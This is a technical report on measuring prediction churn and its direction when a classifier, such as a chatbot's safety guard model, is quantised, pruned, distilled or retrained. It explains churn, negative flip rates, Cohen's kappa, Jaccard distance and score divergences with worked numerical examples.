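# Measuring prediction churn and its direction when a classifier is compressed or updated

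## What is prediction churn, and why can it be large when accuracy has not moved?

Prediction churn is the share of items for which two versions of a classifier predict different classes. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or credit applicants into those likely to repay and those not. Engineers often replace or alter classifiers, and they usually judge the new version by its accuracy, the share of items it classifies correctly. Two versions can have the same accuracy and still classify many items differently.

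### Classifiers and the ways people modify them

Most classifiers compute a score for each item and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. A safety classifier, for example, might score how likely a message is to be harmful on a scale from 0 to 1, then label the message unsafe if the score is above 0.5 and safe otherwise. It can make two kinds of error, passing a harmful message (a miss) or flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

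Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers as guard models, which screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed. This is a strong reason to shrink them. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its parameters so that each takes fewer bits to store, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning deletes parts of the network that contribute little. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

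Other changes are meant to improve a model's predictions. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data, usually for less time and for a narrower task. Retraining produces a new version by starting training again, on fresh data or with a changed design.

Engineers often combine these methods. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard model small enough for an ordinary Android phone. Its developers pruned a 1-billion-parameter model, quantised its weights to 4 bits, and fine-tuned it to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard to recover lost quality. After any such process, anyone who has both the original and modified models can run them on the same items and compare the verdicts.

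### Where the term comes from

A flip is an item on which the two verdicts differ. If 600 out of 10,000 items flip, churn is 6%. Calculating churn doesn't require knowing which verdicts were right, so no labels are needed.

The term "churn", in this sense, goes back to *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016). *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) had already measured the same quantity, under the name "disagreement", between two separately trained models on unlabelled data, as a way to estimate error where labels are scarce. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) extends the term to models trained on two different samples from the same population, and uses "class-flip rate" as a synonym. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports substantial churn between versions of language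 models used to judge search results. Work on compressed language models uses a closely related count called "flips".

Cormier and colleagues divided the changed predictions into wins, where the new version corrects a mistake of the old one, and losses, where it makes a mistake that the old one did not. Later authors mostly call these positive and negative flips. A win and a loss cancel out in the accuracy figure, even though two predictions have changed. Cormier and colleagues call such cancelling changes unnecessary churn and give two reasons to avoid them.

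One is usability. Unexplained changes disorient users, disturb other software that takes the classifier's output as its input, and make faults harder to trace.

The second reason is statistical. Suppose a team has a labelled test set of 10,000 items and makes a small change that affects 0.1% of verdicts. Only 10 items flip, so only those 10 can show whether the change helped. To reject the hypothesis that wins and losses are equally likely at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs at least 9 wins out of 10. With 100 flips it needs 59 wins, with 1,000 it needs 527, and with 10,000 it needs 5,083. Cormier and colleagues describe a common way to get a larger sample, which is to run both versions on a huge unlabelled collection, a billion items in their example, and pay people to label only the flips. A few labels are enough if nearly all the flips are wins, but the team must pay for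 many more if a few real improvements are mixed with many changes that cancel out.

### How far accuracy limits churn

Take a labelled test set and sort its items into four groups: both models right, both wrong, only the original right, only the modified right. Let L be the share of items that only the original model gets right (the losses) and W the share that only the modified model gets right (the wins). Items that both models get right add equally to both accuracies, so the accuracy gain is W − L. Where there are just two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same item must be the same verdict. Every flip is therefore a win or a loss, and

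churn = W + L.

The limits follow in a few steps.

- W + L can never be smaller than the difference between W and L. Churn is therefore at least the difference between the two accuracies.
- Every win is an item that the original model got wrong, so W is at most the original model's error rate. Every loss is an error of the modified model, so L is at most the modified model's error rate. Churn is therefore at most the sum of the two error rates.

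In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the upper limit for any number of classes. With three or more, two models can also be wrong in different ways on the same item, which adds flips that are neither wins nor losses. The limit still holds because two different predictions cannot both be right, so at least one model is wrong on every flipped item. They conclude that "one cannot infer churn from test accuracy".

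In the standard illustration, from Cormier and colleagues, the original model has 90% accuracy and the modified model has 91%. On 10,000 items, the original makes 1,000 errors and the modified model makes 900. Churn depends on how many of those errors fall on the same items. The middle row below is an added case in which the two models err independently.

| Overlap of the errors | Both right | Only original right | Only modified right | Both wrong | Churn |
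|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 9,000 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 1% |
| What independence gives | 8,190 | 810 | 910 | 90 | 17.2% |
| None | 8,100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 19% |

All three rows show the same improvement of one percentage point. In the first row, every flip is a win, so labelling 10 flips is enough to establish the gain. In the last row, a flip has only a 10 in 19 chance of being a win, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that almost 1,000 labels are needed. That looks too low, because they also calculate that 1,000 flips are enough to detect an improvement reliably only if wins outnumber losses by about 1.23 to 1, and here the ratio is 1.11 to 1. Several thousand labels would be safer.

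Churn equals (W − L) + 2L, so it exceeds the net gain by 2L. For a given gain, each loss adds two flips, the loss itself and the extra win that makes up for it. In the worst case above, 18 of the 19 percentage points are unnecessary churn.

If accuracy has not changed, W equals L, and churn can be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. Two models with 90% accuracy can differ on up to 20% of items, compared with at most 1% for two models with 99.5% accuracy. Very high accuracy therefore limits churn, as long as it holds on the items the classifier processes in use. For a classifier that handles a million messages a day, 1% churn would still change 10,000 predictions a day.

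Where a pair of models falls in this range depends on how errors are spread across the items. Madani and colleagues worked this out for models trained by the same procedure on different samples. If such a model gets a particular item wrong with probability e, two of them trained independently differ on that item with probability 2e(1 − e), the chance that one is right and the other wrong. Three procedures can therefore all produce models with 90% accuracy on average but have different churn. If every model gets the same 10% of items wrong and the rest right, churn is zero. If each model has a 50% chance of error on 20% of items and always gets the rest right, churn is 10%. If every item carries the same 10% risk of error, churn is 18%.

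Churn between real models tends to fall between zero and the maximum their accuracies allow. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found churn of about 15% between retrained image classifiers that each had about 76% accuracy, against a theoretical maximum of 48%. A quantised copy starts from the original's own parameters, so it probably repeats more of the original's errors than a model trained from scratch does, but confirming this in a given case requires comparing the two models' predictions directly.

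### Why a changed verdict matters when the average has not changed

People who work with a classifier learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version with 98% accuracy that makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about some patients, even though the system is more accurate overall.

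In an experiment run as a web game, workers hired online judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also have the answer computed, which carried no risk but earned nothing. The assistant's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on all blue squares, so workers could learn when to ignore it. After 75 of 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than teams that had kept the old assistant, because the workers had to learn the pattern again. Performance later settled. The game was designed to show the effect, with simple error patterns and heavy penalties, so it shows that a more accurate update can hurt a team but gives little evidence of how often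 this happens in hospitals or content moderation.

Many of the people affected encounter the classifier only once, so they never learn any pattern in its decisions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) counts quantisation among the updates that can change individual decisions, and mentions loan applicants whom the old model would have approved but the new one rejects. Approving other applicants whom the old model would have rejected does little to help them.

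The complaint is stronger when nothing about the case explains the change. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. For about 30% of texts, at least two of the similarly accurate models gave different verdicts. The researchers compare this to a judge who tosses a coin to decide whether speech may stand, which they consider unfair even when the coin gives the right answer, because a restriction on speech should follow from a rule. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) likewise treats the chance that a person's verdict differs between nearly equally good models as a possible form of inequity. This argument is strongest when the models are equally accurate. A verdict that changes because the new model has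 learned something relevant is not arbitrary in the same way, though the person who receives it may be unable to tell.

### The case against low churn as a goal

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, object to treating all churn as bad. Updates are meant to produce flips from wrong to right. They consider flips from one wrong answer to another harmless, although these cannot occur when the only verdicts are safe and unsafe. They therefore try to reduce only flips from right to wrong, whose frequency other researchers report as a negative flip rate.

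A model whose accuracy rises by five percentage points must change its predictions on at least 5% of items, so a rule against churn would forbid the improvement. Madani and colleagues also warn that stable predictions are not necessarily accurate, because a classifier that labels everything safe will agree perfectly with any retrained copy that does the same.

Reducing churn can also lower accuracy. The usual method is to train the new model partly to match the old model's outputs, but Bansal and colleagues point out that plain imitation also copies the old model's mistakes. Adam and colleagues call this conflict a trade-off between stability and plasticity (the capacity to learn from new data). The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how much weight the old predictions are given. Cormier and colleagues trained new versions towards a corrected form of the old version's predictions. This reduced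 churn in all nine combinations of dataset and algorithm that they tried, typically by about 20% and once by 46%, with hardly any change in accuracy. On one dataset, though, accuracy fell sharply when they gave the old predictions too much weight.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cormier and colleagues preferred less churn only for a given gain in accuracy. The rest of it depends on why a team modified the model. A team that only quantises a guard model wants the same classifier at a lower running cost. With no new data, it has no particular reason to expect wins, so total churn comes close to measuring how far the copy has drifted from what the team wanted. A team that retrains its guard on newly discovered attacks wants some verdicts to flip, and total churn does not show whether the right ones did. Models such as Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which was compressed and then trained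 further, fall between these two cases.

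## How is the total amount of disagreement measured?

Accuracy only loosely constrains churn, so a team has to run both models on the same items and compare their outputs. The simplest measure is churn itself, though many papers report agreement instead, which is 1 − churn. Other measures correct for chance agreement or compare the scores behind the verdicts. All the measures in this section count a change from safe to unsafe the same as a change from unsafe to safe, so they show the size of the disagreement but not its direction.

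### Flips in compressed language models

Developers who compress language models have usually checked the result by its accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) added a measure of changed answers to this kind of evaluation. They argue that a quantised model replaces the original, so its evaluation should include how closely it reproduces the original's answers as well as how many it gets right. Xu and colleagues had defined a similar measure, "label loyalty", in 2021 for compressed versions of BERT, an early language model.

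They tested five chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters under six quantisation schemes. Three schemes stored the weights in 8 bits and three in 4 bits, and some also rounded the intermediate values that a model computes for each input. The seven tasks were MMLU (exam questions with four options), five other multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

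Dutta and colleagues put the accuracy changes at 0 to 2 percentage points, although a few in their tables are slightly larger. Flips reached 13.6%. Some of their MMLU results:

| Model and scheme | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips between right and wrong | Flips including wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit GPTQ | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| Yi 6B, 8-bit bitsandbytes | 0.00 | 3.62% | 5.20% |
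| Llama 2 13B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.14 | 6.49% | 10.01% |
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit SmoothQuant | −2.36 | 13.62% | 20.93% |

In the last row, a loss of 2.36 points requires only 2.36% of answers to flip. The remaining flips, 11.26% of all answers, cancelled out. The flips cancelled out completely in a further test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522% both before and after 8-bit quantisation, yet 12.4% of its answers had changed between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to margins, because the models were less confident in their wrong answers and so changed them more readily.

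Flips may matter to users even when accuracy holds. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-part questions. The quantised versions of Llama 2 70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23 out of 10, against 7.43 for the original, although their MMLU accuracy was within one point of the original's. The evidence is weaker for the smaller models. Llama 2 13B scored higher after SmoothQuant had flipped 8.65% of its MMLU answers, and the researchers attribute the higher score to noise in GPT-4's grading. They describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed, which seems right.

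### Changes from one wrong answer to another

Dutta and colleagues use "flip" more narrowly than this report does. They count an answer that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and they leave out an answer that goes from one wrong option to another. Their count therefore needs an answer key. With three or more possible answers,

churn = right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right + wrong-to-wrong.

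They give two reasons for dropping the last term. When the model writes its answer freely, two wrong answers rarely match word for word, so the term would inflate the count. On multiple-choice questions, users may not care which wrong answer they get. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another raised the total by 19% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, 41% on the science test ARC and 43% on MMLU.

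Readers who compare papers need to check whether each count includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues write that one 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16% of MMLU answers, but their table of flips gives 5.7 to 10.9% for it. The higher range matches the table that includes wrong-to-wrong changes.

A guard model with only two verdicts has no wrong-to-wrong changes, so the narrow count equals churn. The two can differ if the guard also assigns a category of harm. A message that the original model labels "violence" and the modified model labels "fraud" adds to churn over categories, even if both labels are wrong and both models block the message.

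### Distances between scores

A verdict records only which side of the threshold a score fell on. Two other measures use the scores themselves. Suppose the original model gives an item a probability p of being unsafe, and the modified model gives it q. Total variation is then the difference |p − q|. For a model that chooses among many outputs, such as all the words that could come next in a text, it is half the sum of the differences:

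TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

where v runs over the possible outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)].

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and both are usually averaged over many items or words. Total variation never exceeds 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on which model comes first in the formula.

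For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and one item's score drops from 0.99 to 0.90 while another's drops from 0.55 to 0.46, only the second item's verdict flips. Total variation is 0.09 for both items, but KL divergence is 0.071 for the first and 0.016 for the second. KL divergence depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, and the same change in probability alters that ratio most when a probability is close to zero. KL divergence therefore gives extra weight to changes in near-certain scores, which are the least likely to cross a threshold.

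A distance registers shifts in a model's scores before any verdict changes. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore recommends total variation for quantised models, together with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports such a shift in a compressed version of Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. Deleting six of Laya's layers changed only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of item, but its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. A team that looked only at churn would have judged the smaller model nearly identical. If a guard model's scores shifted like this, many verdicts could change as soon as someone moved the threshold.

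Distances between models' predicted probabilities can also show whether flips come only from near-ties, where a tiny difference can change the predicted class. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this on retrained image classifiers using "surrogate churn", which divides each class probability by the model's largest one, then takes half the sum of the differences between models. On a set of small photographs, ordinary churn was 8.0% and surrogate churn was 9.2%. The probabilities differed substantially, so near-ties could not account for all of the churn.

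### How well a distance predicts the number of flips

On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips. This statistic compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, so their combinations of model and scheme rank in almost the same order by either measure. The correlation doesn't show how many flips a given divergence implies, or whether figures from different test sets can be compared.

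In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 language models with 802 altered copies of them. The alterations included several kinds of quantisation and pruning, removing layers, and adding random noise to the weights. At each position in a text, Felicio gave the original and the copy the same preceding words, then recorded both models' probabilities for the next word and whether the most likely word had changed.

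The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. For an average total variation of 0.03, the flip rate is therefore probably around 3%, and most likely between 2.7% and 3.9%.

This near-equality is a regularity in how compression disturbs language models, not a mathematical necessity, so it needs checking for other kinds of disturbance. The two leading options can change places only if total variation at that position is at least half the gap between their probabilities. But a model could move every score from 0.99 to 0.75 without any flips, or flip every item by moving scores from 0.505 to 0.495. Felicio proves an upper limit on flips for a given total variation, and the copies typically reached only 16% of it.

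KL divergence converts into flips less directly, for two reasons. The first is that the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. If compression moves the scores by a small amount ε, the gap between the two leading options also changes in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². Halving the divergence therefore removes only about 29% of the flips. Felicio saw this in models trained in advance to tolerate rounding. Compared with ordinary quantised copies, they had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL divergence but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate, so advertising the improvement in KL divergence overstates the improvement in decisions.

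The other reason is that an average KL divergence doesn't show how the divergence is spread across words. Two texts can both have an average of 0.01 but differ in how often predictions flip. If every word in the first text has a divergence of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If 1% of the words in the second have a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average square root is 0.01. The first text should then show roughly ten times as many flips. Real texts differ less than this, but the factor that converts the square root of KL into flips still varied about fourfold across Felicio's models and texts. It was lowest on mathematics problems, where a few words account for most of the divergence.

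Felicio took pairs of compressed copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and measured how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. With one model and one set of texts, KL divergence misordered only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation. The choice of measure therefore matters to anyone comparing figures from different reports.

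The ratio mostly held in two tests with criteria set in advance. On program code, which the main study did not include, it stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In the second test, on three new models, the ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 copies that used real quantisation software or published quantised weights, though one model's typical ratio on code was 0.91. Felicio did not test fine-tuning or distillation in general and warns against assuming the ratio applies to them.

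Khan and Tiwari tested the relation on Laya, which is closer to a guard model because it returns a decision instead of writing text. For rounded weights, flips per unit of total variation had a median of 0.92, in line with Felicio's result. The relation failed when layers were deleted, which changed the scores far more than the decisions. It also failed on 800 public benchmark questions unlike anything in Laya's training, where the median over all kinds of compression was 1.75. Estimating flips from total variation on those questions would have given little more than half the true number. This is a severe test because Laya performed near chance on those questions, but guard models also receive unfamiliar inputs when users invent new attacks. When a team can run both models on its own data, Felicio recommends counting the flips directly, since that takes no more work than computing a distance.

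Even an accurate estimate of total disagreement helps little in choosing between two good copies. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 quantised copies of two language models on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and instruction-following. Across all copies of each model, higher KL divergence went with lower scores (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers chose the cut-off for "closest" partly because the correlation disappeared below it, which makes the result somewhat circular, but they found much the same when they selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score. Each group had only 16 to 22 copies, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

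Nikolić and colleagues' explanation is that KL divergence follows the number of changed outcomes, while the score depends on whether those changes are improvements. Among the closest copies, the correlation between KL divergence and the number of changes was 0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other. Felicio reports a starker case in which two pruned copies of one model had the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

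Software can also make the KL figure wrong. Exact KL divergence is never negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the words when its inputs came from two 8-bit copies of a small language model. The averages were 19.0% and 4.4% too low, and another of the function's averaging settings gave exactly zero. The errors were worst for copies that hardly differ from the original, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

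### When flags are rare

Most of the tests above use multiple-choice questions, where no single answer is much more common than the others. A deployed guard model, by contrast, probably passes most of what it screens, so two guards would agree on most items just because both rarely flag anything.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for such agreement. Let a be the share of items that the original flags and b the share that the modified model flags. Two models that flagged items at random, at these rates, would agree on a share

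Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the observed agreement is Pₒ, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that chance would produce, and negative for anything lower.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes kappa for quantised language models, but prints the denominator as 1 − Pₒ, which is zero whenever two models agree completely. It also applies kappa to whether each answer is right instead of to the answers themselves, which can give very different results. Suppose two guards are each 95% accurate, make their errors independently, and run on a test set in which half the items are harmful. Their verdicts agree on 90.5% of items and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa for the verdicts is 0.81. Kappa for correctness is 0, because the guards share no more errors than chance predicts. Kappa for verdicts measures how similarly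 two guards behave, and it needs no labels.

Suppose the original flags 100 of 10,000 items and the modified model flags none. Churn is only 1% and agreement is 99%, but the modified model no longer works as a guard. If the 100 flags were correct, it passes every harmful item that the original caught. Kappa is 0 because chance agreement is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, the same as the observed agreement.

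Churn looks harmless here because its denominator includes items that neither model flags. Let B be the number of items that both models flag, D the number that only one of them flags, and n the total number of items. D counts every flip, so churn is D/n. Adding harmless items that both models pass increases n but doesn't change B or D. Adding 90,000 such items to the test set would cut churn from 1% to 0.1%, even though the modified guard would still be just as useless.

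The remedy is to leave out the items that both models pass and divide the flips by the number that either model flags:

flips among flagged items = D / (B + D).

Statisticians call this quantity the Jaccard distance between the two sets of flagged items. Its relation to churn is

churn = D / (B + D) × (B + D) / n.

The last factor is the share of all items that either model flags, so churn cannot exceed it. When that share is 1%, churn of 1% is the worst possible result. The next table applies the three measures to four invented pairs of models, each with 100 flips in 10,000 items.

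| Original flags | Modified flags | Both flag | Churn | Kappa | Flips among flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 1% | 0.98 | 2% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1% | 0.66 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 1% | 0.49 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 100% |

Kappa also separates the four cases, but it is always 0 when the modified model gives every item the same verdict, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. A guard that flags nothing therefore gets the same kappa as one that flags everything, although their churn in the example would be 1% and 99% respectively. Their Jaccard distances are also nearly the same, at 100% and 99%. The Jaccard distance is also unstable when there are very few flags. If the two models flag only ten items between them, a single flip changes it by about ten percentage points. A report should therefore give both churn and the Jaccard distance,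 along with the counts B, D and n from which a reader can calculate them.

The measures compare as follows. None of them shows the direction of the changes.

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, or agreement | Verdicts only | The share of all items whose verdict changed | How many of the flags survived, if flags are rare |
| Flips as Dutta and colleagues count them | Verdicts and labels | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
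| Cohen's kappa | Verdicts only | Agreement beyond what the two flag rates would produce by chance | How many verdicts changed |
| Flips among flagged items | Verdicts only | Turnover among flags, however many harmless items the test set contains | The share of all items affected |
| Total variation | Scores | Movement in scores, even if no verdict changes; its average is often close to the flip rate after quantisation | Which verdicts changed, or how many after other kinds of modification |
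| KL divergence | Scores | Movement in scores, with extra weight on near-certain ones | The number of flips, unless someone has calibrated it on the same model and similar texts |

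## How are flips counted by direction?

The direction of a flip can mean either which way the verdict changed or whether it became right or wrong. For example, when a guard model stops flagging a message, it has made a new mistake if the message is harmful and corrected an old one if it is not.

A toward-safe flip is a verdict that changes from unsafe to safe, and a toward-unsafe flip is the reverse. Counting these requires only the two models' verdicts. Counting negative flips (right to wrong) and positive flips (wrong to right) also requires a trusted label for whether each flipped item is harmful.

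### Counting without labels

Suppose a team runs an original guard and a modified version on the same 10,000 items. The original flags 1,080 items and the modified model flags 1,000. Their verdicts differ on 220 items, so churn is 2.2%. Of these, 150 change from unsafe to safe and 70 change from safe to unsafe.

Each toward-unsafe flip adds a flag and each toward-safe flip removes one, so

change in the number of flags = toward-unsafe flips − toward-safe flips,

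which here is 70 − 150 = −80. Knowing how many items each model flagged gives only this difference. The totals would be the same if 80 verdicts had moved toward safe and none toward unsafe. They would also be the same if the models had no flagged item in common, which would mean 1,080 flips toward safe and 1,000 toward unsafe. To find the number in each direction, the team has to match the verdicts item by item.

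The modified guard is more lenient overall. The verdicts alone don't show whether it has stopped flagging harmless messages or is now passing attacks that the original stopped.

### Four counts from verdicts and labels

Suppose the team has labels for all the items, and 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 harmless. The original classifier misses 100 harmful items and raises 180 false alarms, for a total of 280 errors and an accuracy of 97.2%. Grouping the flipped items by their label and the direction in which the verdict changed gives four counts.

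| Label | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 new misses | 20 recovered catches |
| Harmless | 90 cleared false alarms | 50 new false alarms |
| Total | 150 toward-safe flips | 70 toward-unsafe flips |

The columns add up to the two directions by verdict. The directions by correctness run along the diagonals:

- negative flips = new misses + new false alarms = 60 + 50 = 110
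- positive flips = recovered catches + cleared false alarms = 20 + 90 = 110

Most of the toward-safe flips are corrections, since 90 of the 150 clear a false alarm. The modified model nevertheless misses more harmful items than the original did. Its misses are the original's 100, minus the 20 that it now catches, plus the 60 that it newly lets through, which makes 140. The same reasoning gives 180 − 90 + 50 = 140 false alarms. Dividing each change by the number of items that could have produced that kind of error gives

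change in miss rate = (new misses − recovered catches) / harmful items = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = +4 percentage points,

change in false-alarm rate = (new false alarms − cleared false alarms) / harmless items = (50 − 90) / 9,000 = −0.44 percentage points.

The miss rate rises from 10% to 14%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to about 1.6%. For accuracy, both kinds of error go into one sum:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / all items = (110 − 110) / 10,000 = 0.

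Accuracy stays at 97.2% because the modified model makes 40 more misses and 40 fewer false alarms. This result depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, so a team could make the same modification appear to lower, preserve or raise accuracy by choosing a different test set. If half the items were harmful and each model kept its miss and false-alarm rates, accuracy would fall from 94.0% to 92.2%. If only 1% were harmful, which may be closer to what a deployed guard screens, accuracy would rise by 0.4 points.

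Some published evaluations give only accuracy and the number of flags. A reader can still work out the net change in misses from these, because adding the two kinds of direction together gives

(toward-safe − toward-unsafe) + (negative − positive) = 2 × (new misses − recovered catches).

In the example, 80 + 0 = 2 × 40. Whenever accuracy is unchanged, the net increase in misses is half the net movement toward safe. These totals don't determine the four separate counts. Flips of 150 to 70 by verdict and 110 to 110 by correctness are consistent with anywhere from 40 to 110 new misses.

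The team can count flips by direction without labelling the whole test set. Only items that flipped affect the counts, so it could label those 220 and skip the other 9,780. To turn the counts into changes in the miss and false-alarm rates, it would also need a rough count of harmful items, which it could estimate by labelling a random sample. If harmful items are very rare, that sample has to be large.

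Medical statisticians use a similar calculation to judge whether an additional risk factor, such as a blood test, improves a prediction. They count how many patients move into a higher or lower risk category, separately for patients who later have the illness and those who do not. The net reclassification improvement, which *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* attributes to Pencina and colleagues, is

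[P(up | ill) − P(down | ill)] + [P(down | not ill) − P(up | not ill)].

If "up" means a change from safe to unsafe, the first bracket is the fall in the miss rate and the second is the fall in the false-alarm rate. The example gives −4 + 0.44 = −3.56 points. Unlike accuracy, this figure shows the damage, because each group has its own denominator. But it gives a point of each rate equal weight, which is doubtful for a guard because its two errors have different consequences. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* also points out that the ill patients are often a much smaller group than the healthy ones. The same is usually true of harmful messages compared with harmless ones, so the change in the miss rate tends to be less certain than the change in the false-alarm rate.

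### The negative flip rate

Research on model updates mostly reports direction by correctness. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as

NFR = negative flips / all items.

They wanted to measure what software engineers call regression, where something that worked before an update fails after it. Their example is an app that sorts a user's photographs. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall, but each new mistake on an old photograph feels like a step backwards. Adam and colleagues call the same quantity "relevant churn".

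Yan and colleagues' measurements show why accuracy is a poor substitute for counting flips. When they replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, 3% of the test images were still negative flips. Two copies of ResNet-152 trained from different random starting points both had 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. The researchers infer a negative flip rate of 5.2% by assuming that half of the differences are negative flips. This assumption holds only if the 10.4% excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

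In the 10,000-item example, the negative flip rate is 110 / 10,000 = 1.1%. It can never exceed the modified model's error rate, here 2.8%, so a low figure may reflect only an accurate model. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the value expected if the two models erred independently:

relative NFR = NFR / (original's accuracy × modified model's error rate).

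Independent errors would give a negative flip rate of 0.972 × 0.028 = 2.72%, so the relative rate is about 40%. Two copies of a smaller image classifier, ResNet-18, had a negative flip rate of 6.44% and a relative rate of 30%. The guard in the example has a much lower negative flip rate, but its higher relative rate means it repeats less of the original's behaviour than its accuracy would suggest.

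The negative flip rate also depends on which model comes first, so *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) calls it a directed quantity. Swapping the two models turns every negative flip into a positive one. A team considering a return to an earlier version should therefore recompute the rate with that version as the modified model.

Publishing both the negative and positive flip numbers is more informative than publishing the negative flip rate alone. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports both for quantised models, including a 4-bit build in which 436 decisions got worse and 430 got better.

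### The backward-compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues, whose web game showed how an update can confuse the people who rely on a model, proposed a score for predicting such confusion. It measures how many of the original's correct recommendations survive the update. Bansal and colleagues define it as

compatibility score = items that both models get right / items that the original gets right.

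The original in the example is right on 9,720 items. The modified model gets 110 of these wrong, which leaves 9,610, so the score is 9,610 / 9,720 = 98.9%. The score carries the same information as the negative flip rate once the original's accuracy is known, because

compatibility score = 1 − NFR / original's accuracy.

The negative flip rate and the compatibility score have different denominators. The negative flip rate is the share of all items that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The compatibility score counts only the items the old model got right, where a user's trust was justified, and gives the share that the new model also gets right.

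Compatibility scores can be low even when an update improves a model. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The additional data improved how well every classifier ranked cases by risk, but the scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76.

If both models are accurate, the score is almost bound to be high. The formula gives 0 only if the modified model fails on everything the original got right, not whenever all the errors are new, as Bansal and colleagues write. If two models are each 97.2% accurate, the score cannot fall below 97.1%, even if they have no errors in common, so the example's 98.9% is less impressive than it looks.

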